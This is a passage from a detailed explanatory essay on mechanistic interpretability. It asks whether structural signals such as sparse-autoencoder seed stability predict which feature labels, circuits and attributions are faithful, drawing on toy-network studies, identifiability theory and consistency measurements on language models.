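# Can structural signals inside a model show which of its explanations to trust?

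## What is being explained, and what a structural signal would have to predict

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they turn inputs into outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's weights, often billions of numbers, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Researchers therefore have to explain the network after it has been trained. Many of these explanations are wrong, including some that read very well, and finding out which ones takes experiments on the model. A structural signal would be a property of the model, or of the tool that produced the explanation, that predicts whether the explanation is right and that researchers can measure without testing the explanation.

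An explanation here is a claim about what a part of a model does or why the model gave a certain output. It usually takes the form of a feature label, a circuit or an attribution.

A feature label is a short description of what an internal unit of the model represents. *DECODE* (2026), a paper on failures in automatic labelling, gives the example of a unit that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which would naturally be labelled "mathematics". A unit active on "freind" and "recieve" would get a label about misspellings.

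A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the explanation, carries out a task. For example, a model that has picked up the pattern in the sequence A B C A B will continue it with C. Two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text, can together produce this prediction. The earlier head copies information about each item into the next position, so the position of C holds information about B. At the final B, the later head finds the position holding that information and raises the probability of C, the item there. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), this pair is enough in a small two-layer model, while larger models use a similar but more complicated mechanism.

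An attribution is a score for how much an input or a component contributed to an output. If a model classifies a film review as negative, an attribution method might give the word "tedious" a score of 0.7 and the word "cinema" a score of 0.02.

### Neurons, the residual stream and the sparse autoencoder

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer holds a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes every position separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each one adds its output to it:

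h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The residual stream is a running total, so a researcher can write it at any depth as the original input plus a sum of contributions, and then ask what a single contribution does.

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. Its activation is a single number that the model computes for every token, while the weights stay fixed after training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron's effect as adding one fixed vector, multiplied by the activation, to the residual stream.

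Some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, and these directions overlap slightly. Each neuron is therefore part of several unrelated patterns.

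That account is now in dispute. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the classic examples were misread, and estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in one open model have one main job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that circuits built from plain neurons can be as sparse as circuits built from learned features. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), points out that the number of neurons a model needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged rises from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about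 286,000 in the largest. That count leaves open whether each neuron has one job.

Much of the research on structural signals grew out of the older view, and so concerns features learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Let h be the activations at one place in the model. The encoder computes

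z = ReLU(W h + b)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of z is the activation strength of one feature, and there are usually several times as many features as there are numbers in h. The decoder rebuilds the activations:

ĥ = D z + c

Each column of D is the decoder vector of one feature, the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise, on average over a large body of text,

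‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term, the sum of the activation strengths, pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly. Counting the active features would be more direct, but Barez and colleagues explain that a count gives the training algorithm no useful gradient. They add that designers usually fix every decoder vector at length 1 because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the vectors to compensate, which would leave just as many features active. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

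This loss has no term for meaning or for how the model later uses the activations. The labels come afterwards, usually from a language model that reads passages on which the feature is active. Different dictionaries can also satisfy the loss about equally well, so it doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

### Faithfulness and its neighbours

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg formalised the distinction in 2020, and *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) repeats a related warning that people can tune after-the-fact explanations to please readers and thereby hide a flawed decision process. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a tool that describes activations in sentences.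 A description such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" sounds right but may be false. The same paper treats faithfulness as a matter of degree and counts something as a check only if the explanation could fail it.

Importance to the output is a different property. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes, describes two features that were active on the question "What is the color of grass?" Both fired on green-related text and seemed to promote green-related words. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. But when the team asked for the hex value of green, the code that web designers use for a colour, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. A component's importance can therefore vary between prompts while its label stays the same.

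The label "green" is a fair description of when both features fire. If it is taken to mean that the feature makes the model answer "green", it is false for one of them on the grass question. Much of the confusion about faithful labels comes from not specifying which of these claims the label makes. In Part 1 of their work, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" to the residual stream in two unrelated settings: when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the question is who wrote the Gospel of John. An automatic description of when this neuron fires does not mention John.

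Whether a feature recurs, whether it affects the output and whether its explanation is true are three separate measurements. A feature might reappear every time somebody retrains the SAE, yet have no measurable effect on the output and carry a wrong label. Evidence for one of these properties is evidence for another only if somebody has shown that the two are connected.

Faithfulness also concerns only the model, not the phenomenon the model predicts. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even when a model is perfectly accurate and its explanation is perfectly faithful, scientists are not justified in taking the explanation as a finding about nature, because neither standard involves checking how the phenomenon itself works. For example, a model might diagnose a disease from X-rays by reading a tag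 that one hospital prints on its images. "The model relies on the tag" would be a faithful explanation of the model, but not a finding about the disease.

### How researchers test an explanation

Nobody can read a model's computation directly in human terms, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses. These proxies can also conflict.

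The standard low-compute test for labels is the detection score. EleutherAI, an open research group, described its version in July 2024. For each feature, the test draws fifty passages on which the feature is active, five from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and twenty random passages on which it is inactive. A language model sees the label and a few passages at a time, and must identify those that activate the feature. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive passages, so guessing scores 50%.

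Suppose a feature fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop after don't" is too narrow and misses passages with "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, yet it may score well, because randomly chosen passages where the feature is inactive rarely contain "stop". EleutherAI acknowledges this weakness of random counterexamples. It also found features that the test cannot assess. One was active on a jumble of function words and punctuation, but consistently promoted "she", "her" and similar words. The right label for that feature describes its effect, which only an intervention can test. More generally, a good detection score supports the claim that the label predicts when the feature fires, but does not confirm the feature's causal role. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Position*, a paper on which evidence supports which claims.

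Interventions come in two main forms. Ablation removes a component's activation or replaces it, with zero, with its average, or with its value on a different input. If M is some measure of the behaviour, such as the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, the effect of the component is

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the component replaced)

Steering instead adds a feature's direction to the activations to see whether the output changes as one would expect from the label.

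An ablation can have a large effect because it disrupts many features at once. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which works in a toy model where the true features are known, checks for this by dividing the drop in the target feature's output by the average change in all the other features. A ratio near 1 means that the ablation affected the target about as much as the average other feature. The paper adds that a learned feature's decoder vector can point in exactly the right direction while the encoder fails to activate it when the true feature is present, so even a perfect geometric match still needs to be tested by intervention.

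Even a clean intervention supports only a limited conclusion. If replacing some activations makes a model refuse a request, Joshi and colleagues would conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that this is the model's refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompt.

Researchers can test a label directly by its effect on the network. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used written descriptions of neurons to predict whether each neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. They then had a language model simulate the neuron's strong activations, token by token, from the description alone. Putting the simulated values into the network undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, relative to the most that such a repair could undo. This test is more demanding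 than predicting whether a neuron fires, because a vague label would not restore much.

For circuits the usual measure is the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit recovers. The researcher replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted input, one with the relevant information altered, and computes

share recovered = (M(circuit) − M(corrupted)) / (M(full model) − M(corrupted))

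If the right answer leads by 4 points in the full model, 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the circuit alone, the circuit recovers 75% of the difference between the full and corrupted runs. Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically explain 60 to 80% of the behaviour. They warn that these normalised scores can exceed 1, fall below 0 or become very large when the full and corrupted runs hardly differ. They also recommend ablating the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears, and repeating all the tests with random sets of components of the same size as the circuit.

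Input attributions can be tested in a similar way. One test, described in *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), deletes the words with the highest scores and measures how far the model's confidence falls. The ERASER benchmark instead has the model make its prediction from the highlighted words alone. If the scores are for internal components, a researcher can correlate them with the effects of ablating those components. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a test that does not depend on the form of the explanation. An observer predicts the model's answer to a closely related question with and without the explanation, and a faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate.

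### The candidate signals

The candidate signals that take the least compute come directly from the weights of one SAE. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) computes several before any intervention: the length of a feature's decoder vector, the angle between its encoder and decoder vectors, and its crowding, which is the average similarity between its decoder vector and those of its nearest neighbours. The length carries no information in an SAE that fixes it at 1. A single pass over a body of text adds activation statistics, including firing frequency (how often the feature is active) and measures of whether its activity is spread evenly or concentrated in a few extreme cases.

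Other candidate signals take more work to measure. Seed stability is how often a feature reappears when researchers retrain the SAE on the same model with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Measuring it requires at least one more SAE. Universality is the recurrence of a neuron, feature or circuit in separately trained models, so measuring it requires more models. Researchers have also looked at a component's connections to later components, whether a circuit survives a change of data or settings, and whether different explanation methods agree.

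Structural signals are worth trying because an SAE dictionary holds many thousands of features, sometimes millions. Writing labels is no longer the expensive part. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that running its pipeline on 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small early language model, would cost about 1,300 dollars with an open model and 8,500 with a stronger commercial one, compared with around 200,000 for earlier methods. The price of interventions has not fallen in the same way. Each feature needs its own runs of the model over many prompts, and often somebody has to judge the outputs. Researchers could use a signal that sorted the dictionary beforehand to choose which features to test.

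### What would count as success

A researcher has to choose the signal before seeing the faithfulness results. Otherwise, with a dozen statistics per feature, they will nearly always find one that correlates with those results. The signal and the detection score can also appear related only because both come from the same few passages, since an unusual sample will shift both.

The signal also has to improve on a simple baseline, and the obvious one is firing frequency. If common features reappear more often when the SAE is retrained, and also get better labels because the labelling model has more varied examples to read, then seed stability would correlate with faithfulness without adding any information beyond frequency. A fair test would compare features of similar frequency, or check whether frequency and the signal together predict faithfulness better than frequency alone. Barez and colleagues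 list missing baselines among the field's persistent problems.

Finally, the relationship has to hold on cases that weren't used to find it. Splitting one dictionary at random is a weak check, because SAEs often spread a single concept over several features with similar decoder vectors, and a random split will put these related features on both sides. Holding out a whole layer, dictionary or model is more convincing.

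A signal can look respectable but improve only modestly on the base rate. In an invented example, a researcher has 1,000 feature labels, of which 600 are faithful, so the base rate is 60%. A signal passes 700 of the labels, and 480 of those, or about 69%, are faithful.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal passes the label | 480 | 220 | 700 |
| Signal rejects the label | 120 | 180 | 300 |
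| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Precision, the faithful share of the labels that pass, is 480 out of 700, or 69%. Recall, the share of all faithful labels that pass, is 480 out of 600, or 80%. Choosing 700 labels at random would have included about 420 faithful ones, give or take 7, so the signal's 480 would be statistically significant on any test. Yet nearly a third of the labels that passed are wrong, more than half of all the wrong labels passed, and the researcher has discarded 120 good ones.

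Suppose that keeping the 700 most frequently firing features would have retained 475 faithful labels. The signal would then retain only five more faithful labels per thousand than that baseline. If the baseline had retained only 425, the signal would be useful for choosing which labels to test first, but hardly for certifying them. A researcher with a budget for 300 ablation tests could expect to confirm about 206 faithful labels by drawing from the passing group, compared with 180 by drawing at random from all the labels.

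## Theory and small systems where the right explanation is known

The argument that recurrence is evidence of truth depends on how many explanations fit. If only one fits, independent searches that succeed must all find it. If many fit, two successful searches can find different ones without an error in either. They can also find the same one because both use a method that favours it, whether or not it is true.

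A small sum shows how a method can give the same wrong answer every time or different answers on different runs. Suppose we know only that two numbers add up to 10, and their real values are 3 and 7. A program starts from a guess and changes both numbers by the same amount until the total is right. From (0, 0) it always returns (5, 5), which is repeatable but wrong. From random starting points it returns different answers, such as (6, 4) and (2, 8). All of these answers fit the evidence equally well. A problem is identifiable if unlimited data, together with the criteria for choosing an answer, would single out one answer. This problem is not identifiable, because measuring the total again would not rule out any of these answers.

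The more often unfaithful explanations recur, the less recurrence should raise confidence in an explanation. Suppose 60% of explanations are faithful, and faithful ones recur 90% of the time and unfaithful ones 30%. An explanation that recurs then has an 82% chance of being faithful. If a shared bias makes unfaithful ones recur 90% of the time too, the chance stays at the original 60%.

Nobody can measure these rates directly on a language model, because nobody knows which explanations are right. Researchers have instead studied systems small or artificial enough that the right explanation, or the full set of acceptable ones, is known.

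### Every explanation of a very small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough for a computer to list and check every candidate explanation.

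They tested two strategies. "Where-then-what" first finds circuits by running each part of the network on its own and keeping those that reproduce the full network's answers without error. It then interprets a circuit by assigning each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and a threshold above which the neuron's activation counts as 1. An interpretation is valid if every neuron's activations match its gate, given the values of the neurons that feed it.

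The "what-then-where" approach starts from an algorithm, here a logical formula for XOR, and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate values. To test a candidate neuron, the researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the neuron's activation with the one it had on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the formula predicts. A mapping of the formula onto the network counts as perfect only if the prediction holds for every pair of inputs.

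In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, the circuit search found 85 perfect circuits. These averaged about 536 valid interpretations each, for a total of 45,543. For the other strategy, the team tried only two formulas in this network and found 159 perfect placements, including some for each formula.

A circuit from another of their XOR networks shows how this happens. It has two neurons in each hidden layer, and the paper lists 24 valid interpretations of it. The published thresholds imply that both first-layer neurons have three levels of activation: highest when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. For neuron 1, a threshold of −0.003 separates the lowest level from the other two, so the neuron computes "not both". A threshold of 0.321 separates the highest level from the rest, and then the same neuron computes "neither". Neuron 2 allows the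 same two readings. One of the valid interpretations is this:

| Inputs equal to 1 | Neuron 1: "not both" | Neuron 2: "neither" | Neuron 3: "if neuron 1, then neuron 2" | Output: "not neuron 3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The mirror-image interpretation is also valid. In it, neuron 1 computes "neither", neuron 2 computes "not both", neuron 3 computes "if neuron 2, then neuron 1", and the last two columns stay the same. In both versions, the output depends on neuron 3 and ignores neuron 4, the other neuron in its layer. In another interpretation on the list, the output copies neuron 4 and ignores neuron 3. Ablating either neuron would be a sensible way to choose between these interpretations, but the where-then-what criterion only requires the activations to be consistent with the interpretation.

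Interventions do narrow the set of possible explanations. In the same network, the circuit search produced 114,230 interpretations over 59 circuits, while the what-then-where search tested 56 formulas and found four that fitted, in twelve placements. Some of the remaining variety is only notation, since two of the four formulas differ only in which value of a gate counts as 1. All twelve placements put AND, or its negation, in the same neuron, but they differ in substance over which of two neurons computes OR.

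As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpretation. The interpretation counts are underestimates, because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Training one network on several gates reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

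A practical search returns only one of these explanations. If it always selects the sparsest circuit, it may return the same one every time, and the repetition would reflect that selection rule. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can determine which explanation is right, since it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation for using one extra neuron. They also point out that someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not need a unique explanation. Their counts don't show how often real search methods disagree. Toy networks could also be a special case, although *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found signs of the same non-uniqueness in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

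### Networks with weights set by hand

Training makes the right explanation hard to know, even in a tiny network. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *AttributionLab* by setting the weights themselves. Earlier researchers testing attribution methods had trained ordinary networks on artificial images and assumed that the networks used the features built into those images. To show the risk, the team trained a model on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both relevant. The model reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A faithful attribution would have ignored the centre, and the older kind of test would have marked it wrong.

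Their main hand-built network finds the most common colour in an image, ignoring the background. To detect a colour with red, green and blue values (R, G, B), it uses three small detectors that each output 1 on an exact match, and combines them as

C = ReLU(I_R + I_G + I_B − 2)

which is 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel in the coloured patches therefore matters equally and no background pixel matters, so the correct attribution is known exactly.

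The team scored methods by F1, which combines precision and recall, and set the pass mark at 0.5. Integrated gradients, which compares the image with a blank "baseline" image, failed with the usual black baseline but passed when the baseline matched the true background, a very dark grey. DeepSHAP, which is meant to separate pixels that support an answer from pixels that count against it, found the relevant pixels but often mixed up the two kinds. Passing is weak evidence that a method works, because it might still fail on other networks, but failing is stronger evidence against a method that is supposed to work on any network of this type.

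The team also used the hand-built network to test common checks of attribution methods. One such check, insertion, adds pixels to a blank image in order of their attribution scores and measures how quickly the model's answer recovers. Trained networks often behave erratically on these partly filled images, so the team built a version of their network that reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. They then ranked the attribution methods by each check and compared each ranking with the true one.

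| Check (rank correlation with the truth) | Predictable network | Network erratic on unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Most studies of structural signals measure faithfulness with some intervention. If a signal correlates poorly with that measure, either the signal or the measure could be bad. Researchers can tell which only in a system where the right explanation is known.

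### When a sparse dictionary is unique

To have a known right answer for a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers usually make the data themselves from features they invent. They add these features together in random combinations to make artificial activations, train an SAE on the activations, and check whether it recovers the features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) combines such an experiment with a theorem about when the answer is unique.

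We write the activations as X = AF, where the columns of A are the feature directions and each column of F holds the activation strengths for one input, at most k of them non-zero. Two ambiguities are unavoidable and harmless. The features can come in any order, and doubling a feature's vector while halving its strengths leaves X unchanged.

A worse ambiguity arises when too many features can be active at once. Take three features in a plane, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If only one can be active at a time, the activation (1, 1) must come from the third. If two can be active, it could equally be the sum of the other two. The spark condition rules this out. It requires that no two different codes with at most k active features produce the same activation:

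if A f = A f′, then f = f′

Equivalently, the smallest set of columns in which one is a linear combination of the others must have more than 2k members. In the plane this set has three members, which is enough for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

Song and colleagues adapt the theorem from earlier work on sparse coding. It concerns two dictionaries that satisfy the spark condition and reproduce the same data exactly with k-sparse codes. If the data include a suitable set of examples, the two dictionaries must be identical apart from order and scale. The paper links this to TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features for each input. If decoding any k-sparse code and then encoding the result always returns the original code, the spark condition holds. Otherwise, two different codes could produce the same activation, and the encoder would have to return both for a single input.

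The theorem uses a set of k × C(d, k)² examples, where d is the number of features and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For a dictionary of 16,384 features with k = 20, that is about 10¹³³ activations, while the paper's language-model experiment used 500 million tokens. This many examples are sufficient but not necessary, so real dictionaries may still be unique, though the theorem does not establish that they are. Song and colleagues accept that nobody can verify this condition from a finite sample.

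A unique solution is the true one if the activations really are sparse sums of fixed directions that satisfy the spark condition. But if the activations are something else, every run might settle on the same dictionary without there being any true features for it to match.

### Scoring consistency against known features

To measure how closely two dictionaries agree, Song and colleagues pair up their features one to one and average the similarities:

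PW-MCC(A, A′) = (1/d) · max over pairings of Σ |⟨aᵢ, a′ⱼ⟩| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖a′ⱼ‖)

The pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient is the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between paired decoder vectors from two dictionaries. A score of 1 means the vectors in every pair point in the same direction, up to sign. The score uses the one-to-one pairing with the highest average. Suppose a₁ has similarity 0.9 to b₁ and 0.8 to b₂, while a₂ has 0.85 to b₁ and 0.1 to b₂. Pairing a₁ with its closest match, b₁, would leave a₂ with b₂ and give an average of 0.5. The other pairing gives 0.825, so the score is 0.825.

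When the true features are known, the same calculation can compare a learned dictionary with the true one. The paper calls this score GT-MCC, where GT stands for ground truth. The experiment then tests whether PW-MCC, which requires training two SAEs but not knowing the true features, tracks GT-MCC.

The artificial data had 16 true features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time, and the SAEs also had 16 features. Over five random seeds, TopK SAEs reached a GT-MCC of 0.97. SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty peaked at 0.72 and then gradually fell to 0.63. Those lower scores are less impressive than they look, because with so many directions in eight dimensions, even random ones would match the true features fairly closely. For both types of SAE, PW-MCC rose and fell with GT-MCC during training and ended close to it.

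This does test a structural signal against the truth, but it compares whole dictionaries, mostly at successive moments of the same training runs. It does not show that, within one dictionary, the features that recur are the true ones, which is what a researcher needs to know when deciding which labels to trust. The paper's 2025 preprint comes closer. It measures the overlap between two sets of features from one run, those that best match the truth and those that best match another run. The overlap grew during training but stayed imperfect.

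### Too many features, too few, or the wrong sparsity

In that experiment the SAE had exactly as many features as the data. Nobody knows the right number for a language model, so Song and colleagues also tested a number that didn't match the data.

| Setting | True features | SAE features | GT-MCC (recovery) | PW-MCC (agreement between runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many SAE features | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
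| Too few SAE features | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

An SAE with spare capacity learns several good versions of the same true feature, and different runs learn different versions. The runs therefore disagree, even though each run has a close match for nearly every true feature. An SAE with too little capacity has to leave out or blend features, which lowers both the agreement between runs and the match to the true features.

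However, the two scores are not quite comparable, so some of the gap in each row comes from the scoring. In the first row, GT-MCC averages over only the 80 learned features that the pairing selects, while PW-MCC includes all 160. In the second row, each learned feature has 800 true features to match but only 80 in the other dictionary, and having more candidates produces a closer match even by chance. Still, the first row shows good recovery despite low agreement, which makes it hard to treat consistency as a requirement for trusting a feature, as Song (2026) does in the blog post *Understanding Language Models 2*.

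Agreement can also improve while recovery does not. In another experiment from the preprint, the team sorted 800 true features into groups, so that only features from the same group appeared together. Increasing the number of groups from one to 100 raised agreement (PW-MCC) from 0.62 to 0.67, while recovery (GT-MCC) stayed at about 0.74.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives a clearer case of shared bias. It studies SAEs whose L0, the average number of features active per input, is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built data from five features, with two active on average and one feature tending to appear alongside each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 found all five. They then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary. Training moved the SAE away from that dictionary, and the learned versions of the other four features each absorbed part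 of the first feature.

This happens because an SAE with too few active features can reduce its average error by mixing into one feature a little of whatever usually occurs with it. In a larger example with 50 true features and 11 active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. The paper proves that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training won't settle on it from any starting weights. Retraining with new seeds can't expose this mistake, because the mistake lowers the error in every run. In their basic experiments, Song and colleagues chose active features independently, so the features had no such correlations.

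Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that the average similarity between all pairs of an SAE's decoder vectors is a useful signal, which can be computed from that SAE's weights alone. Blended features have some components in common, so they resemble one another. In the 50-feature example, the average was lowest at the true L0, over five seeds. On Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, the L0 chosen using this signal matched the L0 with the best performance on probing tasks, which test how well single features detect known concepts. The signal helps to choose the L0 for a whole SAE, but does not show which of its features are good.

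In their preprint, Song and colleagues also varied sparsity, using data with eight active features. Recovery was best when k was 8, and it fell sharply for smaller values and more gently for larger ones. As described, the activations had only eight dimensions, where the spark condition can't hold for k = 8, so the theorem doesn't cover this result. Song and colleagues recommend choosing a k that gives high PW-MCC, but warn that high PW-MCC with poor reconstruction may mean the features are consistent but incomplete.

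### Larger artificial tests

Most of these experiments involve dozens or hundreds of unrelated features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a more realistic test with 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. Some features are far more common than others, many are correlated, and some form hierarchies. For example, "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. They gave the SAEs 4,096 features because they assume that SAEs for language models also have fewer features than the model represents.

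No type of SAE recovered the features perfectly. The Matryoshka SAE, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones so that general features come first, recovered them best but reconstructed the activations poorly. Another type used the overlap between features to improve its reconstruction without learning the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar gap between reconstruction and recovery with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions. Three types of SAE, including Matryoshka, explained 67 to 73% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered nearly all of them in one setting. Which SAE appears best therefore depends on how the artificial data are made.

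*SynthSAEBench* is meant as a minimum requirement for SAEs. Its artificial activations are sums of fixed directions, the structure SAEs are designed for, so an SAE that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to check whether popular quality scores for SAEs track true quality. A similar experiment could test how well seed stability tracks the quality of individual features, with firing frequency as the baseline.

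### Consistency on language models

Song and colleagues then measured PW-MCC on two language models. They used dictionaries of 16,384 features for Pythia-160M, a small open model, and 65,536 for Gemma-2-2B. The preprint gives the scores for seven types of SAE.

| Type | How it keeps activations sparse | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the k strongest features for each input | 0.82 | 0.79 |
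| BatchTopK | Keeps k features per input on average over a batch | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | Decides separately whether a feature is active and how strongly | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | BatchTopK with nested dictionaries | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | Penalty that gradually comes to resemble a count of active features | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | Learned threshold for each feature | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard | Penalty on activation strengths | 0.47 | 0.57 |

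The figure of about 0.80 for TopK shows that SAEs can be more consistent than earlier work had suggested. It is a best case, because the team tried several sparsity settings for each type of SAE and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. The ranking also differs from the one in *SynthSAEBench*, where Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features better than BatchTopK. The data and settings were different, so this doesn't refute the ranking, but it is a reason not to choose an SAE type by consistency alone.

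Features that fired more often were much more consistent across runs. For TopK on Pythia-160M, the 127 rarest features had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners in another run. The 10,013 features in the middle of the range averaged 0.84, and the 33 most frequent averaged 0.96. Results on the artificial data may explain this pattern. When some groups of features were more common than others, each group's share of the SAE's dictionary was roughly proportional to its probability raised to the power 1.34, so a group twice as common as another received about 2.5 times as many learned features. The same SAE could therefore have enough capacity, or even too much, for common groups and far too little for rare ones.

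The paper also reports that more consistent features tended to get more similar labels. A language model labeled paired features from two runs, and a separate prompt was used to rate the similarity of each pair's labels from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58, about 83% of the total, had an average rating of 8.3, while pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Each average comes from only 20 sampled pairs, and the comparison does not control for firing frequency.

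Similar labels are not necessarily correct. Two features with nearly the same direction will usually fire on similar passages, so a labelling model will tend to describe them the same way, even when it misses what they have in common. Song and colleagues warn that consistent dictionaries can still yield plausible but unfaithful explanations, and they recommend testing faithfulness separately.

It is unknown whether language models meet the conditions for a unique dictionary. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE's best solution is unique and correct when the true features are extremely sparse, but finds no such guarantee in general. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) shows that features can also be identified when their number is unknown, under conditions on how sparsely they appear. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the simple encoder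 in most SAEs is probably too weak to find the solutions the theory covers. Some features may not be single directions. In an artificial model in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), features confined to a small shared subspace were individually much less stable than other features.

Nobody can convert a PW-MCC of 0.80 on a language model into a rate of feature recovery. In the artificial data, an SAE recovered almost all the features but scored only 0.77, because it had twice as many features as it needed. An SAE with too low an L0 could in principle get the same score if every run blended features in the same way. Telling these cases apart would require knowing how many features the model has and how many are active at once.

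## Retraining the sparse autoencoder with new random seeds

There is no known list of a language model's true features, but with enough computing power, researchers can retrain the SAE with new random seeds and see which features reappear. Some appear in almost every run and others in almost none. Researchers have compared these two groups on how much the language model depends on them and how well their labels score.

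### Deciding when two features are the same

The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers usually match features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one pairing, which PW-MCC uses. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other SAE, even if several features end up with the same partner. This is much faster than the Hungarian algorithm, which took EleutherAI eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory for two dictionaries of 131,000 features. The choice seems to matter little in practice. When Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues tried both methods in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the two sets of matched features had a Jaccard index of 0.978.

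Most studies count two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less. Two features would almost never be this similar by chance. In GPT-2's residual stream, which has 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random vectors to a given feature would typically have a similarity of about 0.14.

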